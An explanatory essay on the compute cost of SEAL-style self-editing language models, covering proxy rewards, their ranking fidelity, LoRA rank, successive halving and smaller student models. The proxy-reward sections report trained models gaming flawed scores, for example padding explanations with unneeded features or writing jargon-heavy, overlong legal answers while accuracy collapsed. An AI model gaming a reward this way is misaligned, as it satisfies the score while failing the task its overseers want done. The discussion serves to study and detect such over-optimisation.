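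The tutors in *The Assistance Dilemma* have between 4 billion and 27 billion weights, so the largest is nearly four times the size of SEAL's SQuAD model. This is only weak evidence that the inner fine-tune keeps self-edit experiments small, because the tutoring work came more than a year after SEAL and the teams may have had very different budgets. Even without an inner fine-tune, *The Assistance Dilemma* tests which parts of its method matter using only the 4-billion-weight model and one random seed.

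These tutoring rewards also measure whether a conversation helps a student that still has it in context. A self-edit has to store the lesson in the student's weights, and training on the same conversation may not do that.

### How does the cost grow with harder tasks?

If a document is 100 times as long as a SQuAD passage and the model writes 100 times as many implications, fine-tuning with SEAL's single-passage settings would take 20,000 training steps instead of 200. At 20 to 100 milliseconds per step, each fine-tune alone would take 7 to 33 minutes, and a round of 750 fine-tunes run one after another would take 3.5 to 17 days. The test would also need about 500 questions to cover the document as thoroughly as five cover a passage.

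The number of steps doesn't have to grow this quickly. When SEAL trains on 200 passages together, it treats each of the 1,000 self-edits as one document, processes eight at a time and makes three passes, which takes only about 400 steps. But SEAL used this setting to test a model that had already learned to write self-edits for one passage at a time. Using it for the outer loop would produce one score for all 1,000 self-edits, without showing which ones helped.

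The arithmetic and the time spent reading weights from memory both grow roughly in proportion to model size, so a 70-billion-weight model could need up to about 110 GPU-hours per SQuAD round, compared with SEAL's 12. The figure might be lower because some of the overhead doesn't depend on model size. The weights alone would also take up about 140 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte H100, so each inner loop would need several GPUs.

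Pari told VentureBeat that SEAL adapted better with larger models. Small models can fail before the outer loop has anything useful to reward. Cheong and colleagues found that earlier Qwen models and those without reasoning often couldn't write usable training data and settings, and they suspect that even an eight-billion-weight model may struggle to invent templates and fill them in. Researchers who choose a small model to save compute may see poor results on a task that a larger model could learn.

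**Long agent tasks.** An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running programs. Zweiger and colleagues imagine agents that write a self-edit after one interaction and use what they learned in the next. To reward such a self-edit, the software would have to test the fine-tuned model on another agent task.

If one attempt took ten minutes, 750 attempts would take 125 hours on SEAL's two GPUs, or 250 GPU-hours, excluding fine-tuning. A 20-second fine-tune would then account for about 3% of each inner loop, so making it faster would save little time. Running many attempts at once could reduce the GPU time considerably. But one attempt may return only a pass or a fail, so each candidate could need several attempts to get a reliable score.

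**Sequences of edits.** A model that keeps learning must also retain what it learned earlier. To check this, researchers can retest it on all its previous passages after every self-edit. The first self-edit requires one passage test, the second requires two, and so on. For k self-edits, the total is

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2

SEAL's experiment on forgetting used eight passages, which gives 36 tests if the model is tested after each edit on every passage it has seen so far. A sequence of 100 passages would need 5,050 tests, and 1,000 would need 500,500. If answering the questions about one passage takes half a second, the tests after the hundredth edit take 50 seconds, which is longer than SEAL's average inner loop.

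Zweiger and colleagues measured forgetting but didn't train the model to avoid it. They suggest penalizing the reward when performance on earlier tasks falls, which would require testing every candidate on earlier passages. With five candidates and three repeats at each step, a 100-edit sequence would need 1,500 fine-tunes and 75,750 passage tests. Testing each candidate on a fixed number of randomly chosen earlier passages would keep the compute per edit from growing, but it could miss forgetting in the passages left out.

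A long sequence of edits also takes time that extra GPUs can't remove, because each edit starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The fine-tunes in a SQuAD round could all run at once. In a sequence, extra GPUs can score several candidates for the same edit in parallel, but the next edit can't start until the best candidate has been chosen.

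## What must a cheaper score get right?

For each SQuAD passage, Zweiger and colleagues used the full scores only to pick the best of five candidates. If every score had been 30 points too high, they would have picked the same candidates. A score that takes less compute therefore has to rank the candidates for a passage correctly, but doesn't have to predict their accuracy.

A proxy reward, or proxy, is a quantity that stands in for the full score and takes less compute to calculate. Its fidelity is how closely its ranking of candidate self-edits matches their ranking by true usefulness. A self-edit's true usefulness is the average accuracy it would produce over many fine-tunes and all the questions someone could fairly ask about the passage. The full score only estimates this average.

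In the ARC experiment, the outer loop keeps every successful candidate, so a proxy also needs a cutoff. If it only ranked the candidates, the loop would reinforce the top-ranked one even on a puzzle where all 15 failed.

### Ranking within one passage

All the candidates for an easy passage tend to score well. A proxy that measured only how easy a passage is would therefore correlate with the full scores across a batch, but it would be useless for choosing between five candidates for the same passage.

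Landesberg (2026) measured this problem on chatbot answers in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all responses, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response GPT-5 rated highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved.

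Landesberg also rescaled five judges' ratings to match the reference scores better. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of the choices, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the ratings.

Ties caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, and two-thirds of the pairs tied. SQuAD scores have a similar problem, since a single test with five questions has just six possible results.

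### How much does a choice gain?

Suppose that the candidates' true usefulness and their scores both follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and that the two are related linearly. Then picking the top-scoring candidate gains, on average,

expected gain = ρ × E[max of n] × σ

The gain is how much more useful the chosen candidate is than the average candidate for that passage. The other symbols are:

- σ is the standard deviation of true usefulness among candidates for the same passage. If they are all equally useful, σ is zero and no score can help.
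- n is the number of candidates.
- E[max of n] is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.74 for 15 and 2.25 for 50.
- ρ is the correlation between score and true usefulness within a passage.

The formula holds because the top score is, on average, E[max of n] standard deviations above the mean score. Each standard deviation in score corresponds, on average, to only ρ standard deviations in usefulness, so the gain is multiplied by ρ.

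For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates E[max of n] as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Because of the double logarithm, the expected maximum grows very slowly, and going from 5 candidates to 50 less than doubles it.

The formula predicts that a score with correlation ρ captures a share ρ of the gain from perfect picking. Landesberg's five judges come close to that:

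| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of the perfect gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 19% |

These are chatbot answers rather than self-edits, and four candidates per prompt are too few to show how a proxy performs with many. A proxy that scores a few extreme candidates wrongly could do much worse with 50 candidates than the formula predicts.

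### The full score is noisy too

Two fine-tunes on the same self-edit can give different results, which is why SEAL averages three. If one run has noise with standard deviation s, and the software averages k runs, the full score's own correlation with true usefulness is

ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²/k)

Zweiger and colleagues don't report σ or s, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose true usefulness varies by σ = 0.05, or five percentage points of accuracy, and each run adds noise of s = 0.10. SEAL runs 15 fine-tunes per passage, three for each of five candidates. It could instead run one for each of 15 candidates.

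| Candidates × repeats | Fine-tunes | ρ | Expected gain | Expected gain with question noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 0.65 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| 15 × 1 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 5 × 1 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The first two rows show almost the same gain, about four percentage points of accuracy. Repeats make each score more reliable, and extra candidates provide more to choose from. With these inputs, the two benefits are nearly equal. The third row shows about two-thirds of that gain with a third of the fine-tunes.

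The last column adds noise from the choice of questions, which repeated training doesn't remove. SQuAD has about five questions per passage, so one more right answer changes a run's score by 20 points. A self-edit that happens to cover those five facts will win however many times the software retrains on it, even if it leaves out most of the passage. The column assumes that this adds another 0.10 of noise to the comparison between candidates. Extra candidates then gain more than repeats, 0.029 versus 0.023. Even with unlimited repeats, five candidates would gain only 0.026. Using more questions per passage would reduce this noise and take far less compute than more fine-tunes.

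The 15 × 1 figures are probably a little optimistic, because with six possible results several candidates will often tie for first place. The Carnegie Mellon project used this split but tested each fine-tuned model three times, which allows finer scores.

Noise also inflates the winning score. In the 15 × 1 example without question noise, the winner scores about 0.19 above the passage's average, while its true usefulness is only 0.039 above. Choosing the winner is still worthwhile, but winning scores greatly overstate how much the self-edits help.

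### A weak proxy over many candidates

Suppose, again for illustration, that a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true usefulness and takes so little compute that the software can apply it to 50 candidates. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2.25 × σ, or about 1.12σ, which is almost the same as the 1.16σ from a perfect score over five candidates. No real score is perfect, and the noisy full score from the 5 × 3 example gains only 0.76σ. The proxy would match that with about ten candidates.

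The proxy saves compute only if writing the 45 extra candidates and scoring all 50 takes less compute than running the full inner loop on five. Its scores must also correlate reasonably well with those from the full inner loop. At ρ = 0.2, even 100 million candidates would fall just short of 1.16σ.

A proxy can save work even if it ranks the options incorrectly. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) describes a simulation with eight options in which the proxy's averages put them in the reverse of their true order. The proxy still reduced the number of true measurements needed, because its random errors were correlated with the errors in those measurements and the method could subtract the shared part. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the noise variance, so about a third as many repeats would give the same precision. For self-edits, the proxy would need to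 be quick to compute and to track the random variation between fine-tunes on the same edit. It would reduce the number of full scores needed but couldn't replace them.

### Why does fidelity fall during training?

A correlation of 0.5 describes the candidates used to measure it. The outer loop then trains the model to write more texts like those with the highest proxy scores. Some of those texts score highly because they are useful and others because the proxy overrates them, so training makes both kinds more common.

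SEAL's results suggest how a proxy for self-edit quality could stop tracking accuracy. Asking for "a long list" of implications raised accuracy to 49.3% before any reinforcement learning, but "a very long list" gave only 45.0%. A proxy that counted implications would probably have looked good at first, then kept rewarding longer lists after accuracy fell. The 4.3-point drop could partly be chance, but a proxy based on length can't show where longer lists stop helping.

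*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the same effect exactly in an example with only five possible outputs. The proxy scores two poor outputs too highly, but the starting model rarely produces them, so the errors have little effect at first. As optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that score highly on the fixed proxy, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as the two overrated outputs become common.

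The fall is usually called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this rise and fall in 2023 with learned reward models, using a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward in the 2023 experiments first grew roughly with the square root of the model's statistical distance from its starting point, then declined.

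Several 2026 experiments, none involving self-edits, train a language model on a proxy while recording a better measure that training never uses. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy is a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the proxy score rose to 72%, but the better measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600.

In a more extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose steadily, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the fall came from missing answers, because the model had been told to put its answer last and reached the length limit before giving it. This was a single training run with a proxy that ignored correctness, so it shows how bad the problem can get rather than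 what to expect from a reasonable proxy.

### Which errors do the most damage?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares several flawed scores on one task. A model has to explain why software rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that mattered in that case. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out the right features exactly. The researchers trained a four-billion-weight model for 150 steps against each flawed score and used the exact score to track how good every explanation really was.

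Before training, they also measured each score's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations first. The model's exact score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, each comes from a separate training run.

| Score used in training | Selection error | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
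| Judgement by a language model | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Exact, with 5% random errors | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.714 |

The missing-rule results support judging a proxy by how well it ranks explanations. By the end of training, the missing-rule score for explanations was more than 0.3 too low, but models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact score.

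The check for "enough" features failed differently. Naming extra features never lowers its score, so the model learned to add unnecessary ones. In one late example, it named eight features when three decided the case. The proxy score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The decision-only check had the highest selection error but did less harm, because nearly every output soon passed it and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal.

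Across the original runs, scores that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as scores that underrated them. Overrating still did more damage when the researchers repeated the work with other software and another model, but the size of the effect changed. The damage from the padding was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten repeats. The experiments also used small models on an unusual task, so their results can't be used to predict how much a flawed proxy would harm SEAL.

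Choosing the proxy with the best test accuracy may not help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that answered directly produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a larger reference judge. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

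The reference judge may share some of the smaller judges' biases. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct-answer side in 42, close to an even split. The evidence that test accuracy is a poor guide is therefore weaker than the seven-to-one count suggests.

The damage may be smaller in SEAL because its outer loop takes only about ten training steps per round, compared with 150 to 600 in most of these experiments. But Sahoo and Shenk's model fell from 50% accuracy to 33% between steps 15 and 45, on a small test of 84 questions. Choosing from 50 candidates instead of five also favours texts that the proxy overrates, even before any training.

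### How to check a cheaper score

Testing a proxy should start with full scores for passages not used to design or train it. The current model should write the candidates in response to its normal prompt, because obviously bad candidates make the test too easy. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at choosing between similar responses. In a small pilot where one model wrote all four responses, as in SEAL, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain.

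For example, a researcher could score eight candidates for each of 25 passages, running the inner loop three times per candidate. That takes 600 inner loops, or 9.6 GPU-hours at SEAL's average per loop. The researcher would then subtract each passage's average from both the inner-loop scores and the cheaper scores, and correlate what remains.

Noise in the full scores lowers this correlation. With the illustrative values from earlier, and no question noise, the full score's correlation with true usefulness is 0.65. A proxy with a true correlation of 0.5 would therefore have an observed correlation of 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.33. With 25 passages, the 95% margin on the observed correlation is roughly ±0.13, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. A check of this size can distinguish a useful proxy from a useless one, but it can't reliably separate two decent ones.

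For each passage, the researcher should also measure how much is lost when the proxy picks the wrong candidate, by comparing the full score of its choice with the scores of the average and best candidates. Noise inflates the best candidate's score if the same runs are used to pick and measure it, so one run should pick the best candidate and the other two should measure it. Using different questions for the two steps would remove question noise as well.

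A few artificial self-edits can show whether a proxy score rewards errors that ordinary candidates don't yet contain. The researcher could add repeated, irrelevant or false implications to a real candidate and see whether its score rises. Arunkumar and colleagues found the flaw in the "enough features" check before any training by testing it on a similar set of padded and incomplete explanations.

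The check has to continue during training because both the model's writing and the usefulness of any given self-edit change. Researchers can test the proxy on fresh candidates from each round to see whether it still ranks them well. If it doesn't, they can retrain a learned proxy, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining brings smaller and smaller gains.

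A simpler safeguard is to run the full inner loop after every round on one self-edit for each of 200 held-out passages. This takes about 3.2 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for a full SEAL round, and measures accuracy to within about three points. Training should stop if the proxy score rises while this accuracy falls. The Carnegie Mellon team found the decline in its "Rewrite" results in the same way, by validating after each round.

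Any extra warning signal should rely on different features from the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk's signal mostly tracked length, which their proxy also rewarded, and the signal rose towards its maximum as accuracy collapsed. They also tracked the gap between gains in proxy reward and gains in true reward, using the first tenth of training as a healthy baseline. But accuracy was already falling during that tenth, so a baseline for self-edits should come from full scores measured before the first outer-loop update.

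## How much do smaller adapters, shorter runs and smaller models save?

Halving the rank of SEAL's SQuAD adapter would save only about 1% of the arithmetic in each fine-tuning run. Shorter runs and smaller models can save much more, but they are more likely to change which self-edit scores highest.

### Smaller adapters

With its scaling factor included, LoRA's update to a layer's weights is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

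where α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. When the layer receives an input x, it calculates Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). The product Wx takes nearly all the work, and its size doesn't depend on the rank r.

The backward pass also needs the frozen weights. In a 28-layer model, the output of layer 5 affects the final error only through layers 6 to 28, so training an adapter in layer 5 requires passing the error signal back through all of those layers' frozen weights.

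A rank-32 adapter on every projection layer of Qwen2.5-7B has about 81 million weights, or about 1% of the model. It accounts for roughly 2% of the operations in fine-tuning, so reducing the rank to 16 saves about 1%. This also halves each adapter's storage, from about 160 megabytes to 80, and its training memory, from about 1.3 gigabytes to 0.65 with a standard optimiser at 32-bit precision. The frozen model still takes up 15 gigabytes. The smaller adapter could help someone with a small GPU, but it would hardly shorten SEAL's six-hour rounds.

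The rank matters slightly more in the ARC experiment, where Zweiger and colleagues used rank 128 on a one-billion-weight model. That adapter has about 77 million weights, or 6% of the model, and halving its rank would save about 4% of the operations.

Actual running times can depend even less on rank. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed LoRA and full fine-tuning on an A100, using batches of four 512-token texts. Each time in the table is the sum of the forward and backward times.

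| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Extra time with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium, 345 million weights | 93 ms | 64 ms | 47% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 142 ms | 104 ms | 36% |
| GPT2-xl, 1.5 billion | 222 ms | 177 ms | 26% |

LoRA was slower even though it needs fewer operations. Ko attributes this to the GPU processing the adapter's small multiplications one after another, which adds delays. A lower rank makes those multiplications smaller but doesn't reduce their number. These delays could take up much of the time in SEAL's small training steps.

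Full fine-tuning still wouldn't suit SEAL. Ko's timings leave out the weight update, which is much larger in full fine-tuning, and the software would have to restore all seven billion weights after every candidate.

Training only the upper layers saves more time, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trained layer. Ko tested this by using PaCA (partial connection adaptation) to train the seven-billion-weight LLaMA2. PaCA trains selected columns of the original matrices instead of adding an adapter. The accuracies are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

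| Training method | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.9% |
| LoRA, all layers | 7 h 17 min | 52.2% |
| PaCA, all layers | 6 h 4 min | 52.0% |
| PaCA, upper three-quarters | 5 h 16 min | 52.0% |
| PaCA, upper half | 4 h 19 min | 47.1% |

Training only the upper three-quarters of the layers took 28% less time than LoRA with almost no loss of accuracy, but training only the upper half lost most of the improvement. Storing new facts from a passage may depend on different layers than MMLU does, so the safe cutoff for self-edits could be higher or lower.

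### Does a lower rank change what the model learns?

*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapter ranks from 1 to 512 on instruction-following and reasoning data. Early in training, the learning curves were almost identical at every rank. Low-rank adapters fell behind later, when they ran out of capacity.

A SQuAD self-edit is unlikely to contain more information than a rank-1 adapter can store. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that neural networks can store two bits per weight, and says typical training text contains about one bit of information per token. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million weights, so it could in principle store 5 million bits, while a passage and its implications contain perhaps 500 bits. But the storage estimate comes from very long training, so it doesn't show how quickly the adapter would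 learn that information.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) warns that too low a rank can slow learning, but also cites a case where a higher rank did worse. When Albert and colleagues fine-tuned the Phi3 model on 15,000 examples in 2024, raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on commonsense questions from 81.8% to 80.3%. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026), rank 16 gave the largest improvement, with diminishing returns for each added weight. Zweiger and colleagues considered only ranks 32 and 64 for SQuAD, so lower ranks remain untested there.

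Changing the rank can also change the best learning rate, as *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) points out. This matters because LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning, according to the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). Thinking Machines kept α constant and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Someone lowering the rank in SEAL should therefore leave α at 64, since lowering it too would weaken the first updates.

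None of these experiments compares self-edits. The risk of putting candidates in the wrong order is probably greatest when they are nearly equal, as the LoRA variants were in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026). The variants differed by at most about two percentage points at any given adapter rank, but their order changed between ranks. On mathematics, a variant called PiSSA trailed ordinary LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks up to 32 and led by 0.33 at rank 256.

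### Shorter runs

Training each candidate for fewer epochs, or passes over its text, saves time. Successive halving also saves time, by training all the candidates briefly and then continuing with only the better half.

Suppose that the model writes 16 candidates and a full fine-tune takes eight epochs.

| Stage | Candidates | Epochs completed by each | New epochs in total | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
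| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | | | 40 | 30 |

Successive halving takes 40 epochs and 30 tests, compared with 128 epochs and 16 tests for training all 16 candidates to the end. To keep the total at 40 epochs, the software has to save each adapter and the optimiser's state between stages. If it retrained the remaining candidates from scratch at each stage, the total would be 64 epochs.

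*Faynt* (2026), a project that trains models to play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, used this method to choose training settings. It started with 16 trials and cut them to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, carrying the optimiser's state forward between stages. With equal amounts of training in each stage, the search needed 31 units of training, where one unit is one trial run for one stage. Running all 16 trials through all five stages would have needed 80.

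For SEAL, the benefit depends on how much of the 28.8-second inner loop is spent on training. The next table assumes that a full eight-epoch loop takes 28.8 seconds and that each additional test adds the same overhead as the first. It also includes a simpler version that cuts candidates only once. All 16 train for two epochs, and the best four continue to eight, for a total of 56 epochs and 20 tests.

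| Training time in a full loop | Test and overhead | All 16 to the end | Successive halving | One cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 3.8 s | 461 s | 239 s | 251 s |
| 10 s | 18.8 s | 461 s | 614 s | 446 s |

Successive halving nearly halves the total time if training takes most of the loop, but when testing and overhead take most of it, the extra tests make the search a third slower than running everything to the end. The single cut saves nearly as much in the first case and is still slightly faster than running everything to the end in the second, so it is the safer choice until someone has timed the parts of SEAL's inner loop.

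Software can also reduce the number of test questions at each stage. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) applies successive halving to test examples when choosing between existing adapters. This method matched the results of testing every adapter equally, with substantially fewer evaluations. However, the experiment had 200 test examples per task, while a SQuAD passage has about five questions.

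A larger batch would also shorten the run. With 20 documents, raising the batch size from 1 to 4 cuts ten epochs from 200 steps to 50, which could save a lot if small steps take most of the time. Zweiger and colleagues considered both sizes for single passages and chose 1, but they don't report how much accuracy the larger batch lost. Thinking Machines found that LoRA sometimes handles large batches worse than full fine-tuning does, and that raising the rank doesn't help.

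### Which self-edits would an early test reject?

Successive halving assumes that the candidate that would finish best is in the better half at each cut. If that candidate has a 90% chance of surviving each of three cuts, it reaches the last stage only 73% of the time. Nobody has measured how often the best self-edit survives a cut.

LoRA starts slowly because matrix B begins at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. Thinking Machines found that runs under about 100 steps therefore need a higher learning rate, roughly 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning instead of the usual 10. A one-epoch run on 20 documents has only 20 steps. At SEAL's normal learning rate, it may leave most candidates near the untrained model's accuracy, with so many tied scores that the first cut would be close to random.

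The content of a self-edit can also affect how soon it shows results. A rewrite that states the main facts in several ways trains the model on them repeatedly in each epoch, while a list of implications may state each fact only once. The rewrite could therefore score higher after one epoch but lower after ten. Longer self-edits get more training steps per epoch. Comparing candidates after the same number of steps would remove that advantage, but the first test might come before the model has trained on all of a long list.

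In pretraining experiments, the run that leads early doesn't always finish best. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) tested whether partial runs could identify the best value of a training setting. Picking the current leader worked early for a model with 3.3 billion weights but failed for one with 1.7 billion. Predicting each run's final loss from the shape of its curve worked for both, after 10% of training for the larger model and 30% for the smaller. That method relies on a detailed loss curve and a reference run, while SEAL's score comes from five yes-or-no marks, which provide much less information.

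Researchers can still learn from a run that stops early. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) argues that, for a fixed compute budget, many short runs can be better than fewer long ones. It trains a predictor on both short and long runs, so the choice of mixture doesn't depend on the short runs alone.

An ARC self-edit sets its own learning rate and may combine a low rate with many epochs, so that the model learns slowly but still succeeds. An early test would probably reject such a self-edit. Stopping every candidate after one epoch would also change the instructions that the test is supposed to score. Testing each candidate after the same fraction of its planned run would be fairer, but the candidates would then use different amounts of compute.

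Successive halving also fits ARC's reward poorly. The outer loop keeps every self-edit that solves the puzzle, but halving from 16 candidates leaves only two. Most candidates may also fail after very little training, so their pass-or-fail scores wouldn't show which ones to continue.

Early tests would be more useful for finding broken runs than for choosing between good candidates. A short run might reveal a damagingly high learning rate, like those in the Carnegie Mellon project, well before a full run would finish.

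The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes Hyperband, a 2018 method that runs several versions of successive halving at once. Some versions start with many candidates and very short runs, others with fewer candidates and longer runs. This mix protects against misleading early results but saves less compute. With 5 to 15 candidates per input, SEAL has few to divide among several versions.

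Researchers could directly check how often the eventual winner would have survived each early cut. During ordinary full runs, they could test each model after one, two and four epochs as well as at the end, which would take little extra work.

### Smaller models

In SEAL's experiments, the same model writes the self-edits and trains on them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a variation in which a teacher model writes the self-edits, a student model trains on them, and the outer loop rewards the teacher for the student's improvement.

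The model that trains on the self-edits could be much smaller than the one that writes them. For example, Qwen2.5-7B could write five candidates for a passage, and Qwen2.5-0.5B could train on each one and answer the questions. Fine-tuning the smaller model would need about a fifteenth as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the 7B model. Reading its weights from memory for the forward and backward passes would take under a millisecond per step instead of about ten.

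The saving in time may be much smaller. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers and the 7B model has 28, so the GPU receives almost as many instructions per step. If those instructions take most of the time, the smaller model would be only slightly faster. SEAL's timings make this plausible, because its ARC runs with a one-billion-weight model used about as many GPU-seconds as its SQuAD runs with a seven-billion-weight model.

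A smaller student can also rank the candidates differently because it starts with different knowledge. It may lack facts that the 7B model already has, so self-edits would earn reward for teaching them. It may also need details spelled out that the larger model could infer. If the final aim is to improve the 7B model, the outer loop could end up training a model to write self-edits that suit the small model instead. If the student is too weak to learn from any of the candidates, they will all score about the same.

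### The December 2025 study of small training runs

The most detailed evidence on whether rankings transfer from small models to larger ones comes from pretraining. AI companies often train small models on several possible datasets, then train a much larger model on the dataset that gave the best results. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested when this method identifies the best dataset for the larger model.

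Researchers comparing datasets usually train every small model with identical settings so that the comparison looks fair. But the team training the large model will tune its settings for the chosen dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore define the best dataset as the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning the settings for it.

Comparing datasets by training a model on each with identical settings can lead researchers to choose the wrong one. Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-Small, which has 125 million weights, on a dataset called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text. At one ordinary learning rate, the original dataset gave better results on both validation loss and the average of five benchmarks. The stricter version did better on both when the learning rate was slightly higher. Batch size, weight decay and the amount of training data affected the rankings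 less.

To explain the reversal, they consider a single training step with learning rate η. The change in validation loss is approximately

Δloss ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b

The number *a* measures how well the update direction given by the training data's gradient matches the direction that would reduce validation loss. The number *b* measures how sharply the loss curves along that update. The term with *a* matters most at a low learning rate, but at a higher one curvature can reverse the ranking of self-edits.

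Suppose, as an invented example, that dataset 1 has a = 3 and b = 100, and dataset 2 has a = 2 and b = 20. Dataset 1 reduces the loss more at η = 0.001, but at η = 0.05 it reduces the loss by 0.025, compared with 0.075 for dataset 2. The two reductions are equal at η = 0.025.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal, usually between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. They tested this on 23 datasets: ten mixtures of subject areas, three established web datasets, six levels of quality filtering and four levels of deduplication. The small models had 70 to 125 million weights, and the large ones were GPT2-Large, with 774 million, and Pythia-1B. For each dataset, they searched over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight-decay values for the large model. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

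They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. With GPT2-Large as the target:

| Small model's learning rate | Correlation with the tuned large model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Standard, 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ depending on the model | Below 0.75 |
| Very low | Above 0.92 for all three small models |

For GPT2-Small and Pythia-1B, the correlation rose above 0.95. The paper's introduction gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for this result, but a figure caption gives 10⁻⁶. The very low rates also led to better choices of dataset. At the standard rate, the best of the few top-ranked datasets could have a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than that of the true best.

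The low learning rate made the rankings vary less between random seeds, so researchers may need fewer repeat runs. It doesn't reduce the compute for each run, since each run still processes the same amount of text.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer. If two datasets have different best achievable losses, training a wide enough network on each, for enough steps at a low enough learning rate, will rank them correctly on average. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the training data cover the whole input space. It also requires a minimum learning rate, because the results can't show which dataset is better if the network's weights barely change. This minimum falls as the number of steps rises.

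### What may not carry over to self-edits

The 23 datasets differ in subject, quality and repetition. SEAL compares a few texts that one model wrote about the same passage, and these probably differ much less. A high correlation across varied datasets therefore doesn't show that a small student could be used to pick the best of five similar self-edits.

Wang and colleagues studied single-epoch pretraining with about 20 tokens per weight, or 2.5 billion tokens for GPT2-Small. They left repeated training on the same data to future work. SEAL trains an already pretrained model on perhaps 500 tokens, repeated ten times, and then tests its recall of particular facts.

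A learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with the 10⁻³ that SEAL uses for SQuAD, might be too low to change a single answer over about 200 steps. Every candidate would then get the same score. The software could instead measure small changes in the probability of each correct answer, but that would be a different reward from SEAL's.

There may be no learning rate that is both low enough to rank self-edits reliably and high enough to show a difference between them. In Wang and colleagues' approximate formula, the upper limit falls when the candidates are more alike and when small batches make the gradients noisier. SEAL has similar candidates and a batch size of 1, both of which lower that limit. Its short runs also raise the minimum learning rate needed to show a difference.

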